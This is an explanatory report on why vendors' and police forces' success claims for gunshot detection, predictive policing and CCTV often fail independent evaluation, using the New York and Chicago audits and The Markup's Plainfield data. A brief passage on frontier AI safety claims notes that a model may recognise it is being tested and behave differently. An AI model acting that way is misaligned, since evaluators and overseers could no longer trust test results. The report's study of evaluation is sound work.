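# Why deployers' own success claims for AI systems often fail independent evaluation

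## What deployers claim and what it takes to check it

SoundThinking, which sells the gunshot detection system ShotSpotter to police forces, says the system is 97% accurate. According to the New York City Comptroller's 2024 *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight*, city police confirmed a shooting behind 13% of the ShotSpotter alerts they answered in June 2023.

The first figures on how well an AI system works usually come from its deployer, which here means any organisation that sells, runs or releases the system, such as a vendor, police force or AI developer. Independent evaluation tends to come later, from people who don't gain from the result and don't let the deployer decide the measure, the data or what they may publish. Their results are often less favourable than the deployer's, and sometimes just different. In some cases, the deployer was partly right and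 the critics had weak evidence. Much of the longest experience with these disputes comes from policing.

### Three police technologies

Closed-circuit television (CCTV) uses cameras that feed a control room, where operators may watch live, or a system that mostly records. The Youth Endowment Fund's *CCTV Technical Report* (2023) lists town centres, car parks, public transport, hospitals and residential areas among the usual sites. Britain had about 100 systems in 1990 and more than four million less than two decades later, according to figures collected in *CCTV surveillance for crime prevention* (Piza, Welsh and colleagues, 2019). Most of the evidence concerns ordinary cameras without AI, but it is relevant because cameras have the longest record of outsiders checking deployers' claims. That record includes 40 years of evaluations, and systematic reviews (studies that gather all the evaluations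 meeting a set standard) going back to 2002.

*Gunshot Detection* (Mares, 2022), a guide for police, explains how acoustic systems use a grid of microphones to locate a gunshot. Sound travels about 1,125 feet a second, so a microphone 1,125 feet further from the gun than its neighbour records the bang one second later. The system calculates the gun's location from several such differences. Software then classifies the noise as gunfire, fireworks, an exhaust backfire or something else. With ShotSpotter, the vendor's employees also listen to the recording and look at the waveform before they alert the police. The whole process should take less than a minute.

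Predictive policing uses data to forecast where crime will happen or who will be involved in it. *Place-Based Predictive Policing* (2025), the National Academies' record of a 2024 workshop, includes the law professor Andrew Ferguson's account of three early tools. One treated burglaries like earthquakes, which raise the risk of aftershocks nearby, and marked areas of 500 by 500 feet for officers to patrol. Another added seasons, holidays and sporting events to the crime records. The last mapped physical features that raise the risk of crime, such as gas stations that stay open late. Many of the early programmes have ended or changed, but ordinary police software still includes forecasting.

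### Four kinds of claim

Sales material tends to blend separate claims. SoundThinking puts its accuracy figure beside the statement that ShotSpotter can help shorten response times, save gunshot victims and collect more evidence. Confirming the accuracy figure would not establish any of these benefits.

A detection claim is that the system recognises what it is supposed to. Checking it requires a set of events whose true nature somebody has established without the system's help, and a count of both misses and false alarms. *SoundThinking's Black Box Gunshot Detection Method* (2023), a law review article, lists the proper steps as validation testing, verification of the algorithm and error-rate analysis, and argues that the company largely ignored them. Testers can count misses reasonably well by firing a gun at a known time and place and seeing whether an alert arrives. In fairness to the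 company, false alarms are harder to count. As Mares points out, officers who find nothing at a street corner may be standing where a firework went off, or where somebody fired a gun and then picked up the casings.

A prediction claim can be checked only if the forecaster fixes the forecast in advance and someone compares it with what happens. A raw hit rate means little, since crime clusters in the same places year after year. The criminologist Jerry Ratcliffe told the National Academies workshop about a Swedish study in which past crimes alone forecast nearly as well as richer data, so the fair test for expensive software is whether it beats a map of last year's offences. The choice of crime data also matters, because reports depend on who calls the police, and arrests depend partly on where police already go. Once officers act on the forecasts, accuracy is harder to measure, because a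 patrol that deters a burglar can make a good forecast look wrong.

An outcome claim is a claim that something people care about improved, for example that shootings fell. Mares points out that accurate systems are not necessarily effective. Rossi (1987), in *The Iron Law Of Evaluation And Other Metallic Rules*, traced the failure of social programmes to three sources: a wrong theory of the problem, a wrong theory of how to act on it, and poor delivery. All three apply to machines too. A gunshot sensor could work perfectly and change nothing because the shooter leaves before a police car can arrive, or because no car is free. Arrests and gun recoveries are not conclusive evidence of a better outcome either, since both rise with police effort.

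Evidence that a system predicts accurately can easily be mistaken for evidence that it improves outcomes. Youngsub Lee of University College London told the workshop how a review team had ranked 161 studies of place-based predictive policing by strength of evidence. Randomised field tests that also checked whether crime had moved elsewhere ranked highest, and tests that ran an algorithm on old crime records ranked lowest. A test on old records can show that the algorithm would have picked the right streets, but it cannot show that crime would have fallen, because no officers patrolled those streets in response to its predictions.

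A safety claim is a claim that a system will not cause serious harm. Developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, make such claims in risk reports, which are published arguments, with evidence, about how dangerous their models are. These claims are hard to check because they cover events nobody has seen yet. If a model does something dangerous once in 10,000 uses, a tester who tries it 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. A clean record is therefore weak evidence unless the testers went looking for failures, had enough access to provoke them, and can explain why their tests would have caught the harm in question. Unlike cameras and microphones, an AI model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, which is known as evaluation awareness.

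### Accuracy when the event is rare

Suppose sensors pick up 1,000 loud bangs, of which 50 are gunfire. The system flags 45 of those 50 and 95 of the other 950.

| | Gunfire | Other noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 45 | 95 | 140 |
| No alert | 5 | 855 | 860 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right, which here is 45 plus 855 out of 1,000, or 90%. Recall is the share of real events that the system catches, 45 out of 50, which is also 90%. Precision is the share of alerts that are right, 45 out of 140, or 32%. The vendor can truthfully advertise 90% even though officers who answer the alerts find a real shooting only about one time in three.

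What drives the two figures apart is the base rate, meaning how common the event is among all the cases the system examines. Here it is 5%. In general,

precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate)),

where the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless noises that the system flags, here 95 out of 950, or 10%. Take the same system to a place where half of all bangs are gunfire and its precision rises to 90%. Where only five bangs in 1,000 are gunfire, precision drops to about 4%. Accuracy stays at 90% throughout, which is why it is such a poor guide to what an alert is worth. In the original example, a box that never sent an alert at all would be 95% accurate.

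The meaning of a percentage depends on what it is a percentage of. SoundThinking also advertises a false positive rate below 0.5%, but it counts false positives as a share of all alerts. By that definition, the imaginary system above has a false positive rate of 68%, since 95 of its 140 alerts are wrong. The company is therefore in effect claiming very high precision, and a low base rate cannot by itself explain the gap between its figures and New York's. The two sides must also differ over which alerts count as errors.

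### What would have happened anyway

Anyone who says that a system reduced crime is comparing the crime that happened with the crime that would have happened without the system, which evaluators call the counterfactual. Nobody can observe the counterfactual, so evaluators have to estimate it, and the simplest estimate is the crime figure from before installation. But a before-and-after comparison that doesn't also track a place without the system can suggest success even if the system had no effect.

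If ten districts each average 20 shootings a year over the long run, chance will still move the yearly counts around. One year they might record 14, 16, 17, 18, 20, 20, 21, 22, 24 and 28. Suppose the city then installs sensors in the three worst districts, which had 74 shootings between them. Even if the sensors have no effect, the best guess for those districts the next year is their long-run average of 60, a fall of 19%. This is regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme values to be followed by more ordinary ones. Shootings in the three quietest districts will probably rise from 47 to about 60, but the city is unlikely to publicize that increase.

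Seasonal changes can also make a system look effective. If a neighbourhood regularly has 30 shootings in summer and 18 in winter, sensors that go live in September will appear to have cut shootings by 40% by the end of February. Comparing the same months of different years removes this error, but not the one caused by regression to the mean.

A comparison area helps with both, provided it resembled the treated area beforehand. Suppose shootings fall from 74 to 52 in the sensor districts and from 74 to 60 in three equally violent districts without sensors. The deployer could announce a 30% drop, but a better estimate of the system's effect is the 13% difference between 60 and 52. Chance could account for much of that difference too, because the numbers are so small, which is one reason evaluators want many areas and long records. Random assignment is better still, because it keeps anyone from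 choosing the treated areas on the basis of a bad year.

The classic real case comes from road safety. Connecticut had a record 324 traffic deaths in 1955, and its governor, Abraham Ribicoff, ordered a severe crackdown on speeding. Deaths fell to 284 in 1956, and Ribicoff announced that the programme had saved 40 lives. In *Reforms as Experiments*, Campbell (1969) compared those two numbers with Connecticut's figures for other years and with those of comparable states. Deaths had changed by similar amounts before, the crackdown had followed an exceptionally bad year, and deaths fell in the other states as well. So part of the drop was regression to the mean, and Ribicoff had overstated the crackdown's effect. But Connecticut kept improving faster than its neighbours through 1959, and Campbell concluded that the crackdown had done some good.

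Some deployers concede that they cannot show their system caused an improvement. In December 2026 the city council of Phoenix, Arizona, voted to spend up to $6.1 million on five more years of FireFLY, a rival to ShotSpotter. In *Phoenix renews $6M contract for controversial gunshot detection tech* (Buchanan, 2026), a police commander said that crime had dropped in the targeted areas but that there were too many variables to credit the sensors. That seems right, because the department had added most of the sensors at about the time it opened two real-time crime centres, and a before-and-after comparison cannot separate their effects. Many studies have a similar weakness. Piza and colleagues cite a 2011 finding that more than 55% of studies of public surveillance lacked even a comparable control area.

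### Degrees of independence

Campbell used the term "trapped administrators" for officials who have promised success so firmly that they cannot risk an honest evaluation. His mock advice to them was to "pick the very worst year, and the very worst social unit". A vendor with a contract up for renewal is in much the same position. How free an evaluation is from that pressure depends on who pays for it, who chooses the question, who holds the data and who decides what the public sees.

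A deployer that reports its own results controls the whole evaluation. The Phoenix police say, based on an internal evaluation, that FireFLY cut response times from 18 minutes to 12. The figure may well be correct, but outsiders need the underlying records to check it.

In a commissioned audit, outside analysts check the claim, but the deployer pays them and supplies both the question and the data. One example is Edgeworth Economics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy, 2019-2022* (2023). SoundThinking hired the consultancy to check its accuracy figures against SoundThinking's own records, which include an error only if a police client reported it. Edgeworth's work was substantive and included tests of whether clients who seldom report errors distort the result. Still, SoundThinking overstates what an audit of its own records can show when it describes the figure as "independently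 verified".

Having the customer commission the evaluation makes some difference. Gettleman and Kendall's *Evaluation of Fayetteville's ShotSpotter Installation* covers the system's first 18 months in the North Carolina city. They did the study for a research centre at Duke University's law school, at the city's request. A city has reason to find out whether it is wasting money, but also some reason to hope for a favourable result.

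Control over publication can matter as much as money. In the early 2000s the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, hired academic teams to evaluate its anti-burglary projects. Tim Hope, one of the academics, wrote in the Centre for Crime and Justice Studies' *Things can only get better* (2005) that the ministry published its own, more favourable analysis. He said it wrote up only one of his team's case studies, a project where burglary had almost halved, and never commented publicly on another, where burglary rose 14%. Hope was a party to the dispute, and his estimates rest on a statistical model. But readers can weigh his account only because he and his colleagues were free to publish it, which they did in a journal.

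Public auditors and researchers with outside funding are more independent of the deployer. New York's Comptroller chose measures that the police department rejected, and published the findings along with the department's objections. The National Institute of Justice, a federal research agency, funded a study of ShotSpotter in Chicago and Kansas City. According to Route Fifty's *What cities should know about ShotSpotter technology* (2024), written by one of the researchers, the study used more than 15 years of data, compared covered areas with similar uncovered ones, and had produced five peer-reviewed articles by July 2024.

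An evaluator's independence from the deployer does not make up for a bad study design, and a good design can matter more than independence. Rossi's "stainless steel law" is that the better designed an assessment is, the more likely it is to find no effect, mainly because good designs rule out the possibility that people in a programme would have improved anyway. He called his laws slightly overdrawn and listed many exceptions.

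The most independent evaluators collect their own data, which is slow and costs money. Campbell thought that a few hundred five-minute films of Connecticut's highways each year, taken at random times and places, would have shown at moderate cost whether drivers had slowed down, but nobody made them. The New York auditors were free to publish but had to rely on the police department's records, which did not track whether alerts that officers could not confirm at the scene were later found to be shootings.

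## Audits of gunshot alerts against police records

### Where the 97% comes from

SoundThinking counts only the errors that police clients report, and its own staff decide what happened in each case. According to Edgeworth Analytics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy* (2022), the forerunner of the 2023 audit, staff can find a false positive (ShotSpotter announced gunfire when there was none), a false negative (it detected a shot but dismissed it as another noise), a miss (it did not detect the shot), or a location error of more than 25 metres. They can also reject the report because the police were wrong or because the system isn't meant to detect that kind of shot, such as one fired indoors.

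From 2019 to 2021 the company sent its clients 672,496 alerts. Edgeworth put accuracy over those three years at 97.69% and false positives at 0.36% of alerts, or about 2,400 false alarms. False positives therefore make up only about a sixth of the errors it counted. The rest are shots that the system missed, misclassified or mislocated. The system may give few false alarms, but police also have more reason to report a missed shooting, which leaves them with a victim or shell casings and no alert, than an alert that led them to an empty street corner.

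To test whether clients' reporting habits distort the figures, Edgeworth's analysts first removed the clients that reported possible errors least often. Removing everyone at or below the 10th percentile lowered the 2019 accuracy figure from 97.39% to 96.65% and changed the figures for later years less. The analysts then restored those clients and assumed that each had reported as often as the client at the 10th percentile and that every additional report exposed a real error. Accuracy again fell by less than 1%. They also compared the company's monthly scorecards with the underlying data and recalculated the totals. These checks show that the company calculated its figures correctly and that the average isn't high because a few clients rarely report errors.

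This test cannot detect underreporting that all the clients share. If every police force reported only one false alert in 20, Edgeworth's results would look the same because no client would stand out, but the true false positive rate would be about 7%. To rule that out, the analysts would have needed an independent record of what each noise was. On the same grounds, Matthews, Murray and Dean (2022) argue in *The need for rigorous software verification and validation of ShotSpotter* that error reports are no substitute for controlled tests.

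In *Response to Campaign Zero Claims*, a rebuttal to an activist group, SoundThinking says that clients have a financial reason to report false alerts because its contracts guarantee at least 90% accuracy, count false positives as errors and cut fees if the system falls short. This argument is reasonable for contracts that work that way, but New York's does not.

The number of noises the company must sort through also makes a false alert rate below 0.5% hard to achieve. *SoundThinking's Black Box Gunshot Detection Method* cites a letter to a Chicago city committee about 11 months of 2021, during which ShotSpotter's algorithm classified about 691,000 noises in the city as gunfire. The company's human reviewers overruled the algorithm on 648,332 of these and sent the other 43,060 to the police. If fewer than 0.5% of those alerts were false, the reviewers let through at most about 215 of nearly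 650,000 harmless noises, or one in 3,000, with less than a minute to judge each. The company says its reviewers must detect gunfire with 99% accuracy to qualify. If they wrongly passed 1% of the harmless noises, they would have sent out about 6,500 false alerts, or 15% of the total. The real share could be much lower, since many of the rejected noises may have been easy to recognise.

### New York's contract formula

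New York's police have more than 2,000 ShotSpotter sensors and had paid the company $45.4 million for the service by mid-2023. Since March 2022 the contract has required a score of at least 90% on this formula:

score = published alerts / (published alerts + missed shootings + false negatives)

If a borough's score misses the target in two months of a quarter, the department gets a credit worth two weeks of that borough's fees. Auditors for the New York City Comptroller found that the department had deducted such credits for two quarters of 2022, so the target was enforced at least some of the time.

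The formula resembles recall, except that it counts every alert as a detected shooting whether or not anybody fired a gun. In Manhattan in February 2022, ShotSpotter sent 105 alerts, missed 25 confirmed shootings and wrongly dismissed another five:

105 / (105 + 25 + 5) = 105/135 = 78%

Suppose the system had also sent police after 100 firecrackers that month:

205 / (205 + 25 + 5) = 205/235 = 87%

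The score would have reached 90% with 165 firecrackers. There is no evidence that the company padded its alerts, but when a reviewer was unsure about a noise, sending the alert could raise the score but not lower it.

Police had confirmed the 30 undetected shootings by other means, so a proper recall figure would also count only confirmed shootings among the alerts. If 20% of the 105 alerts were confirmed, which is about the highest rate the auditors found citywide in any month they sampled, the system detected 21 shootings and missed 30. Recall would then be 21/51, or 41%.

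The auditors used the police department's own tracking records to see how many alerts led to a confirmed shooting. The department confirms an alert if officers find a gun, ballistic evidence or video, or if there is a victim, an eyewitness, an arrest or a 911 call reporting a shooting. The New York City Comptroller published these counts:

| Month | Alerts | Confirmed shootings | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
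| July 2022 | 788 | 161 | 20% |
| September 2022 | 993 | 169 | 17% |
| January 2023 | 1,115 | 129 | 12% |
| February 2023 | 1,074 | 99 | 9% |
| March 2023 | 1,239 | 104 | 8% |
| April 2023 | 1,127 | 144 | 13% |
| May 2023 | 1,041 | 127 | 12% |
| June 2023 | 940 | 122 | 13% |

Over the eight months, police confirmed 1,055 shootings from 8,317 alerts, or about one for every eight alerts.

The auditors picked July 2022 because it had the lowest contract score of that fiscal year. It also had the fewest alerts and the highest confirmation rate of the eight months. In the first half of 2023, the contract score rose above 90% in all five boroughs while the confirmation rate fell to between 8% and 13%. Eight hand-picked months are too few to establish a pattern, and the season may explain some of the difference. But a system that sends alerts more freely would produce this combination of higher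 contract scores and lower confirmation rates.

### Chicago's dispatch records

Two reviews of Chicago's records in 2021 had already found similar figures. The first was by the MacArthur Justice Center, a legal group that filed a court brief supporting a defendant who wanted a hearing on ShotSpotter's reliability. The group used city dispatch data from July 2019 to mid-April 2021. It reported in *ShotSpotter is a Failure. What’s Next?* (2022) that 89% of the alerts led police to no gun-related crime and 86% to no crime at all, which it counted as about 40,000 "dead-end" deployments.

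*The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology*, published by the city's Office of Inspector General in August 2021, covers 50,176 alerts from January 2020 through May 2021. The city had recorded an outcome for 41,830 of them, and 4,556 of those (10.9%) were crimes that probably involved a gun. The better-known figure of 9.1% comes from dividing by all 50,176 alerts, which counts every alert without a recorded outcome as a failure.

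The inspectors also kept duplicates in the count. The city had tagged 8,379 ShotSpotter events as duplicates, and 8,346 alerts had no recorded outcome. Because the two numbers are so close, many of the alerts with no outcome may be second alerts for an incident already on file, in which case 10.9% is the fairer figure. The choice of crimes also affects the share slightly. The inspectors counted every homicide, although about a tenth of Chicago's homicides in 2020 were not shootings, and they left out 766 reports of criminal damage to vehicles and property, some of which may have involved bullet holes. Adding all 766 would raise the share to 12.7%.

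All of these figures are close to one alert in ten, but the other nine are harder to interpret. About 70% of the recorded outcomes carry the code for "other police service", which doesn't show whether a gun was fired. The inspectors therefore concluded only that alerts "rarely produce documented evidence of a gun-related crime". They added that if missing records partly explain their results, the police department's record-keeping hinders any serious evaluation. MacArthur went further and called the deployments "unfounded", which its data could not show. Matthews and colleagues made a similar mistake when they wrote that police had found no victim, witness, gun or casings after 45,620 alerts. That total includes all the alerts with no recorded outcome.

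SoundThinking also hired Edgeworth Analytics to review the MacArthur study. According to Edgeworth's *Independent Analysis of the MacArthur Justice Center Study on ShotSpotter in Chicago*, the dispatch code reflects only what officers found when they first arrived, and nobody updates it later. The code can therefore miss a wounded person who has already left for hospital or a bullet hole that a resident finds the next morning. To show how much the codes miss, Edgeworth looked at 911 calls reporting that somebody had been shot. Police had entered a gun-related outcome for only 49% of these calls (1,430 of 2,897) in districts with ShotSpotter and the same share in other districts, although it is unlikely that half of the callers were wrong.

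This is probably the best evidence for the vendor, and it rules out reading MacArthur's 89% as a false alarm rate, but it does not show that the alerts were right. The 49% is more than four times the share for ShotSpotter alerts. Some gap is expected because a bullet that hits somebody leaves more evidence than one that hits nothing, and Edgeworth itself warns that the two percentages are not comparable.

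Chicago's reporting habits also bear on the national 97% figure. According to the MacArthur Justice Center's *Research Findings*, the city's police never complain to the company when they answer an alert and find nothing. SoundThinking rejects this criticism but gives no figures for Chicago. The inspectors' monthly counts add up to 34,167 alerts in 2020, about one in seven of the company's alerts that year. If a tenth of Chicago's alerts were false and went unreported, they would add about 1.5 percentage points, three times the advertised false positive rate, to the company's overall rate.

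Errors can also do harm after the officers have left, because alerts that nobody confirmed can still give an area a reputation for gunfire. The inspectors read 72 reports of street stops that mentioned ShotSpotter but did not match a particular alert by number. In 10 of them, officers cited how many alerts the area had as part of their reason for stopping or searching somebody.

Results from other cities are hard to compare with these because the measures differ. The MacArthur Justice Center cites an Atlanta analysis in which 3% of alerts led police to casings, and a Houston one in which police linked 54 of 2,330 alerts to an arrest. An arrest rate is an even weaker measure of accuracy than a confirmation rate, since most shooters are gone by the time police arrive. Supporters of the technology don't really dispute that police find nothing on most visits. The Manhattan Institute's *Thinking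 Through the ShotSpotter Debate* credits sensors with leading police to casings and guns they would otherwise have missed, but warns that departments will probably have to answer many alerts to find evidence of one shooting.

### What an unconfirmed alert means

New York's records are more useful than Chicago's here, because its police distinguish alerts they could not confirm from alerts they judged wrong. Of the 940 alerts in June 2023, they confirmed 122 as shootings and labelled 47 "unfounded", for instance because the noise came from firecrackers. The remaining 771 were "unconfirmed", meaning that officers found too little evidence to say that anyone had fired a gun.

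If all 771 were false alarms, precision was 122/940, or 13%. If all 771 were gunfire, it was 893/940, or 95%. The records cannot narrow that range. Precision could even be slightly below 13%, because a 911 call reporting a shooting can be enough to confirm an alert, and neighbours mistake fireworks for gunfire too.

Much of the public discussion focused on the lower limit. The Comptroller, Brad Lander, told CBS News that ShotSpotter "got it wrong 87 percent of the time" and spoke of officers chasing construction noise and car backfires. Audacy presented the same figure as a false-alarm rate in its headline, *NYC surveillance tech on shootings gives false alarms 87% of time*. Lander's auditors had been more careful. They reported 82% of the June alerts as unconfirmed and 5% as unfounded, and police had identified only that 5% as false.

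But 5% is itself ten times the false positive rate that SoundThinking advertises. New York may have been an unusually difficult place for the system, or June an unusually bad month. The national totals make this a strained explanation, though. For 2022, Edgeworth Economics put false positives at 0.36% of 270,367 alerts, or about 970 among all clients for the whole year. At 47 a month, New York would produce 564 a year, more than half of that total, from about 5% of the alerts. More likely, most of the alerts that New York officers considered unfounded never entered the company's count, either because the department didn't report them or because the company's staff disagreed. (In SoundThinking's *Why the MacArthur Justice Center Report is Wrong*, the company gives its own false positive rate as 5%, but it credits the figure to Edgeworth, so this is presumably a misprint for 0.5%.)

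How much of the 771 was gunfire depends on how often a real shot leaves something that police find. If the confirmed alerts were all real,

precision = share of alerts confirmed / share of real shootings that police confirm.

For SoundThinking's figures to hold in New York that June, police must have confirmed only about 13% of the real shootings the system reported. If they confirmed a quarter, precision (the share of alerts that were real shootings) was 52%. If they confirmed half, roughly the share in Edgeworth's analysis of calls about people shot in Chicago, precision was 26%. That is probably too low, because most gunfire hits nobody and leaves less evidence, but no one has measured the right number for New York.

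There are good reasons to think that police often fail to confirm real shots. Shooters may pick up their casings, and SoundThinking also points to witnesses who leave or refuse to talk, guns that leave less evidence, and officers' limited time to search. These problems apply equally to 911 calls. The company also argues that an alert is itself digital evidence of gunfire, but that is circular when the question is whether alerts are accurate.

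The same circularity affects the company's frequent claim that 80% to 90% of gunfire goes unreported to 911. One source for the claim is a Brookings Institution study of Washington, D.C., which used ShotSpotter data to count the shots and found 911 calls for only about 12% of them. If some of those alerts were not gunfire, residents reported a higher share of the real gunfire than that. In New York, police received 911 calls about 89 of the 122 confirmed shootings in June 2023. That share is biased upwards, because a call helps to confirm a shooting. But the other 33 shootings are evidence in the system's favour, since police might not have learned of them without the alerts.

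The New York police objected that later evidence might confirm more shootings, but they did not track that evidence and could not say how many. The auditors replied that the department should start tracking it and publish the results before renewing the contract. The department said it was open to a better standard but that the auditors had not proposed one. It also said it could not feasibly complete an evaluation before the renewal date, and warned that dropping ShotSpotter could endanger the public. SoundThinking said the audit focused on the wrong metrics, Smart Cities Dive reported.

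### Officer hours and response times

The auditors estimated that officers spent an average of 32 minutes on each unconfirmed alert in June 2023 and 20 minutes on each unfounded one. At those averages, the 771 unconfirmed and 47 unfounded alerts took 426.9 hours of officer time, or about 36 twelve-hour shifts, if one officer answered each alert, and twice that if two did. The department replied that officers already on patrol do this work, so it causes no overtime. It also noted that the recorded closing time is not always when officers leave.

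A search at the scene of a real shooting can be worthwhile even if it turns up nothing, so calling all of these hours wasted repeats the mistake of the 87% headlines. The time lost to false alarms that month was between the 16 hours spent on unfounded alerts and the full 427.

The department's strongest practical argument for ShotSpotter is speed. The auditors found that police responded faster to its alerts than to 911 calls, but the difference was smaller than the gap in the public figures. In those figures, responses averaged about four minutes for alerts and almost nine for critical 911 calls, a gap of about five minutes. But critical calls also include robberies, burglaries, knife assaults and other crimes. When the auditors compared alerts only with 911 calls about shots fired outdoors, the June 2023 averages were 3 minutes 50 seconds for alerts and 5 minutes 28 seconds for calls, a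 difference of 1 minute 38 seconds.

The police called this comparison meaningless because the response time for a 911 call is counted only from the call, and people may hesitate before calling. That objection is fair, but the response time for an alert also leaves out a delay, because ShotSpotter took an average of 43 seconds to process the noise and notify the police. Counting from the shot itself, officers arrived after 4 minutes 33 seconds with an alert, and after 5 minutes 28 seconds plus the caller's delay without one. If callers waited one minute, the gain was just under two minutes. Nobody has measured the delay, so the auditors' figure may well be too low, but the claimed five-minute gain would require callers to wait about four minutes on average, which is a long time.

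### Tests with known sounds

Better record-keeping would help, but police records can never fully establish how accurate a detector is, because officers arrive after the noise has stopped. In a controlled test, the testers know beforehand whether each sound will come from a gun or a firecracker.

Matthews and colleagues quote a SoundThinking vice-president who stated, in answer to a 2021 subpoena, that nobody had carried out live-fire testing as part of the service in any police district in Chicago, one of the company's largest markets. The company says customers test the system thousands of times every night, but this use can count as testing only if somebody finds out what each noise was.

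The company has run some live-fire tests elsewhere. *SoundThinking's Black Box Gunshot Detection Method* describes one held on a quiet autumn night, in open car parks and playing fields with an unusually high density of microphones. Those conditions are easier than a street of tall buildings, and the study did not measure false positives. Two older trials, from 1997 and 2006, took place before 2011, when the company took over the human review from local police. Brendan Max, who wrote the article, is hardly neutral, since he works for the Cook County public defender, whose clients may face ShotSpotter evidence in court. But his main objection is sound, because a test that uses only gunshots cannot show how often the system mistakes other noises for gunfire.

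A rival system called SECURES was tested better in Hampton and Newport News, Virginia. Organisations independent of the developer planned and ran the test, and they fired guns and set off fireworks to measure both missed gunshots and false alarms. In their 2011 report, they said that dispatch records and officers' reports could help show whether a detector was useful to police but could not establish its accuracy. They also cautioned that any police agency would need to test the system in its own coverage areas, because buildings and background noise change the results.

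ShotSpotter's reviewers also need testing, since they overrule the algorithm so often. Most of this could be done without firing a gun, by slipping recordings of known sounds into the reviewers' ordinary work and counting their mistakes. Fingerprint examiners once told courts that their method had virtually no chance of error, but a later study of 169 examiners found one false match in every 645 comparisons. Reviewers would have to classify about 9,000 harmless recordings without a mistake before testers could be 95% confident that the true error rate was below one in 3,000.

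Even perfect tests of this kind would not give the precision of alerts in New York, because precision also depends on the base rate. To measure it, investigators would have to examine a random sample of ordinary alerts much more thoroughly than patrol officers can, using door-to-door inquiries, private camera footage and hospital records. If they could resolve 100 of the 771 unconfirmed alerts from June 2023, they could estimate that month's precision to within about eight percentage points. Some cases would probably stay unresolved, which would widen the margin, but it would still be far narrower than the current range of 13% to 95%.

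## Checks of crime forecasts against later crimes

A crime forecast should be easier to check than a gunshot alert because it gives a place and a time in advance. Anyone who has both the forecasts and the later crime reports can count the matches, but few outsiders have had both.

### From past crimes to patrol boxes

Place-based forecasting software takes in police records of past crimes (what happened, where and when) and produces a list of small areas for officers to patrol on the next shift. The best-known product is PredPol, which its makers renamed Geolitica in 2021. Benbouzid, in *Values and Consequences in Predictive Machine Evaluation*, gives the equation behind it, which in words is

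risk in a place now = the place's background rate + a boost from each recent crime nearby

The background rate is how much crime the place usually has. The boosts, modeled on earthquake aftershocks, fade if no new crime follows. According to the policy group Upturn, officers then see a map of the 20 highest-ranked boxes.

*Evaluation of the MPS Predictive Policing Trial* (Bryant, Azhar and colleagues, 2015) describes a much simpler forecasting model that analysts at London's Metropolitan Police built themselves. It gives a crime from the past week three times the weight of one from three weeks ago, gives more distant crimes less weight, and highlights the ten 250-metre squares with the highest totals in each borough.

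### Scoring a forecast

Bryant and colleagues define the hit rate as the share of crimes that happen inside the forecast boxes, which is the same thing as recall. It says nothing about precision, and it is easy to raise by flagging more ground, since a forecast that covers the whole town catches every crime. Chainey et al. (2008), in *Predicting Spatial Patterns of Crime*, therefore introduced the prediction accuracy index:

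index = (crimes captured / all crimes) / (area flagged / total area)

If a forecast for the English town of Reading flags 0.314 of the town's 40.39 square kilometres (0.78%), and 54 of 1,286 thefts from vehicles (4.2%) happen there, its index is 4.2/0.78, or 5.4. The flagged area had 5.4 times as many of these thefts as an average part of Reading of the same size. Areas chosen at random would score about 1. Crime is so concentrated that scoring above 1 is not difficult, and in *Plotting Predictive Crime Curves* (2019) the criminologist Andrew Wheeler described values of 3 to 5 as unimpressive.

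Bryant and colleagues point out that a vendor can also inflate the index by enlarging the study area. If Reading's boundary took in another 40 square kilometres of crime-free farmland, the same forecast would score almost 11. The index also does not account for how long a forecast lasts, although more crime will fall inside a box that stays in force all day than inside one that expires after eight hours.

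### The Plainfield predictions

In 2021, reporters at The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology, came across PredPol's forecasts for 38 American police departments on an unsecured server, through a link on the Los Angeles police website. To judge the forecasts' accuracy, they needed to know which of the forecast areas officers had visited. The company says that patrols deter crime, so an area without crime could mean either a wrong forecast or a successful patrol. Only two of the 38 departments supplied any patrol records, and only Plainfield, a New Jersey city of about 54,000 people, supplied more than a couple of days' worth.

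The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) covers 23,760 predictions that the software made for Plainfield from 25 February to 18 December 2018. The reporters excluded 129 predictions for boxes that officers had visited, which left 23,631. They counted a prediction as right if police later recorded a crime of the predicted type inside the box during the predicted shift, which lasted 11 hours and 15 minutes. To allow for imprecise addresses, they enlarged the 500-foot boxes to 600 feet by 600 feet, which increased the area of each box by 44% and made predictions more likely to count as right.

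Fewer than 100 predictions matched a crime, a success rate below 0.5%. The Markup published details for the two largest categories:

| | Robbery or aggravated assault | Burglary |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions | 5,722 | 10,141 |
| Reported crimes | 139 | 116 |
| Crimes that matched a prediction | 20 | 8 |
| Share of predictions that were right | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| Share of crimes caught | 14% | 7% |

(The 20 robberies and assaults account for 32 correct predictions, because some predictions overlapped.)

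The main article, The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes*, emphasizes that the algorithm was right less than 1% of the time. But the police recorded only 336 crimes of the predicted types in the whole period. Even with perfect foresight, no more than about 1.4% of the 23,631 predictions could have been right, unless several covered the same crime. The low percentage therefore mainly reflects how rarely such crimes occur in a small box during a single shift, and the company's decision to issue 80 predictions a day in a city that averaged about one such crime a day.

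A better test is to compare the boxes with chance. Plainfield covers about six square miles. At any moment, about nine robbery-and-assault boxes were in force, covering roughly 1.9% of the city. 14% of robberies and assaults fell inside them, about seven times the share expected from randomly placed boxes. The burglary boxes covered about 3.4% of the city and contained 7% of burglaries, about twice the share expected by chance. That was eight burglaries instead of about four, a gap small enough that luck might explain it. The Markup concluded that the software did "slightly better than blindly throwing darts at a map", which is fair for burglary but too harsh for robbery and assault.

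Forecasts can beat chance and still not be useful. For every robbery or assault it predicted correctly, the software issued 286 predictions of such crimes. Officers would have needed about 95 hours to visit all 286 for 20 minutes each, the average length of Plainfield's recorded patrols, and each visit would have covered only 3% of the shift.

A fair test would still compare the forecasts with a plain map of past hot spots or with an analyst's choices. The Markup cites a Seattle study in which 4.5% of blocks had half of all reported crime over 14 years, about 11 times their proportionate share, though the researchers picked those blocks with hindsight. The Markup did not test the Plainfield predictions against such a map, and nobody else seems to have published that comparison. The Markup released its data and code, so somebody could map the spring's hot spots and count how many of the autumn's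 crimes fell in them, although the numbers would be small.

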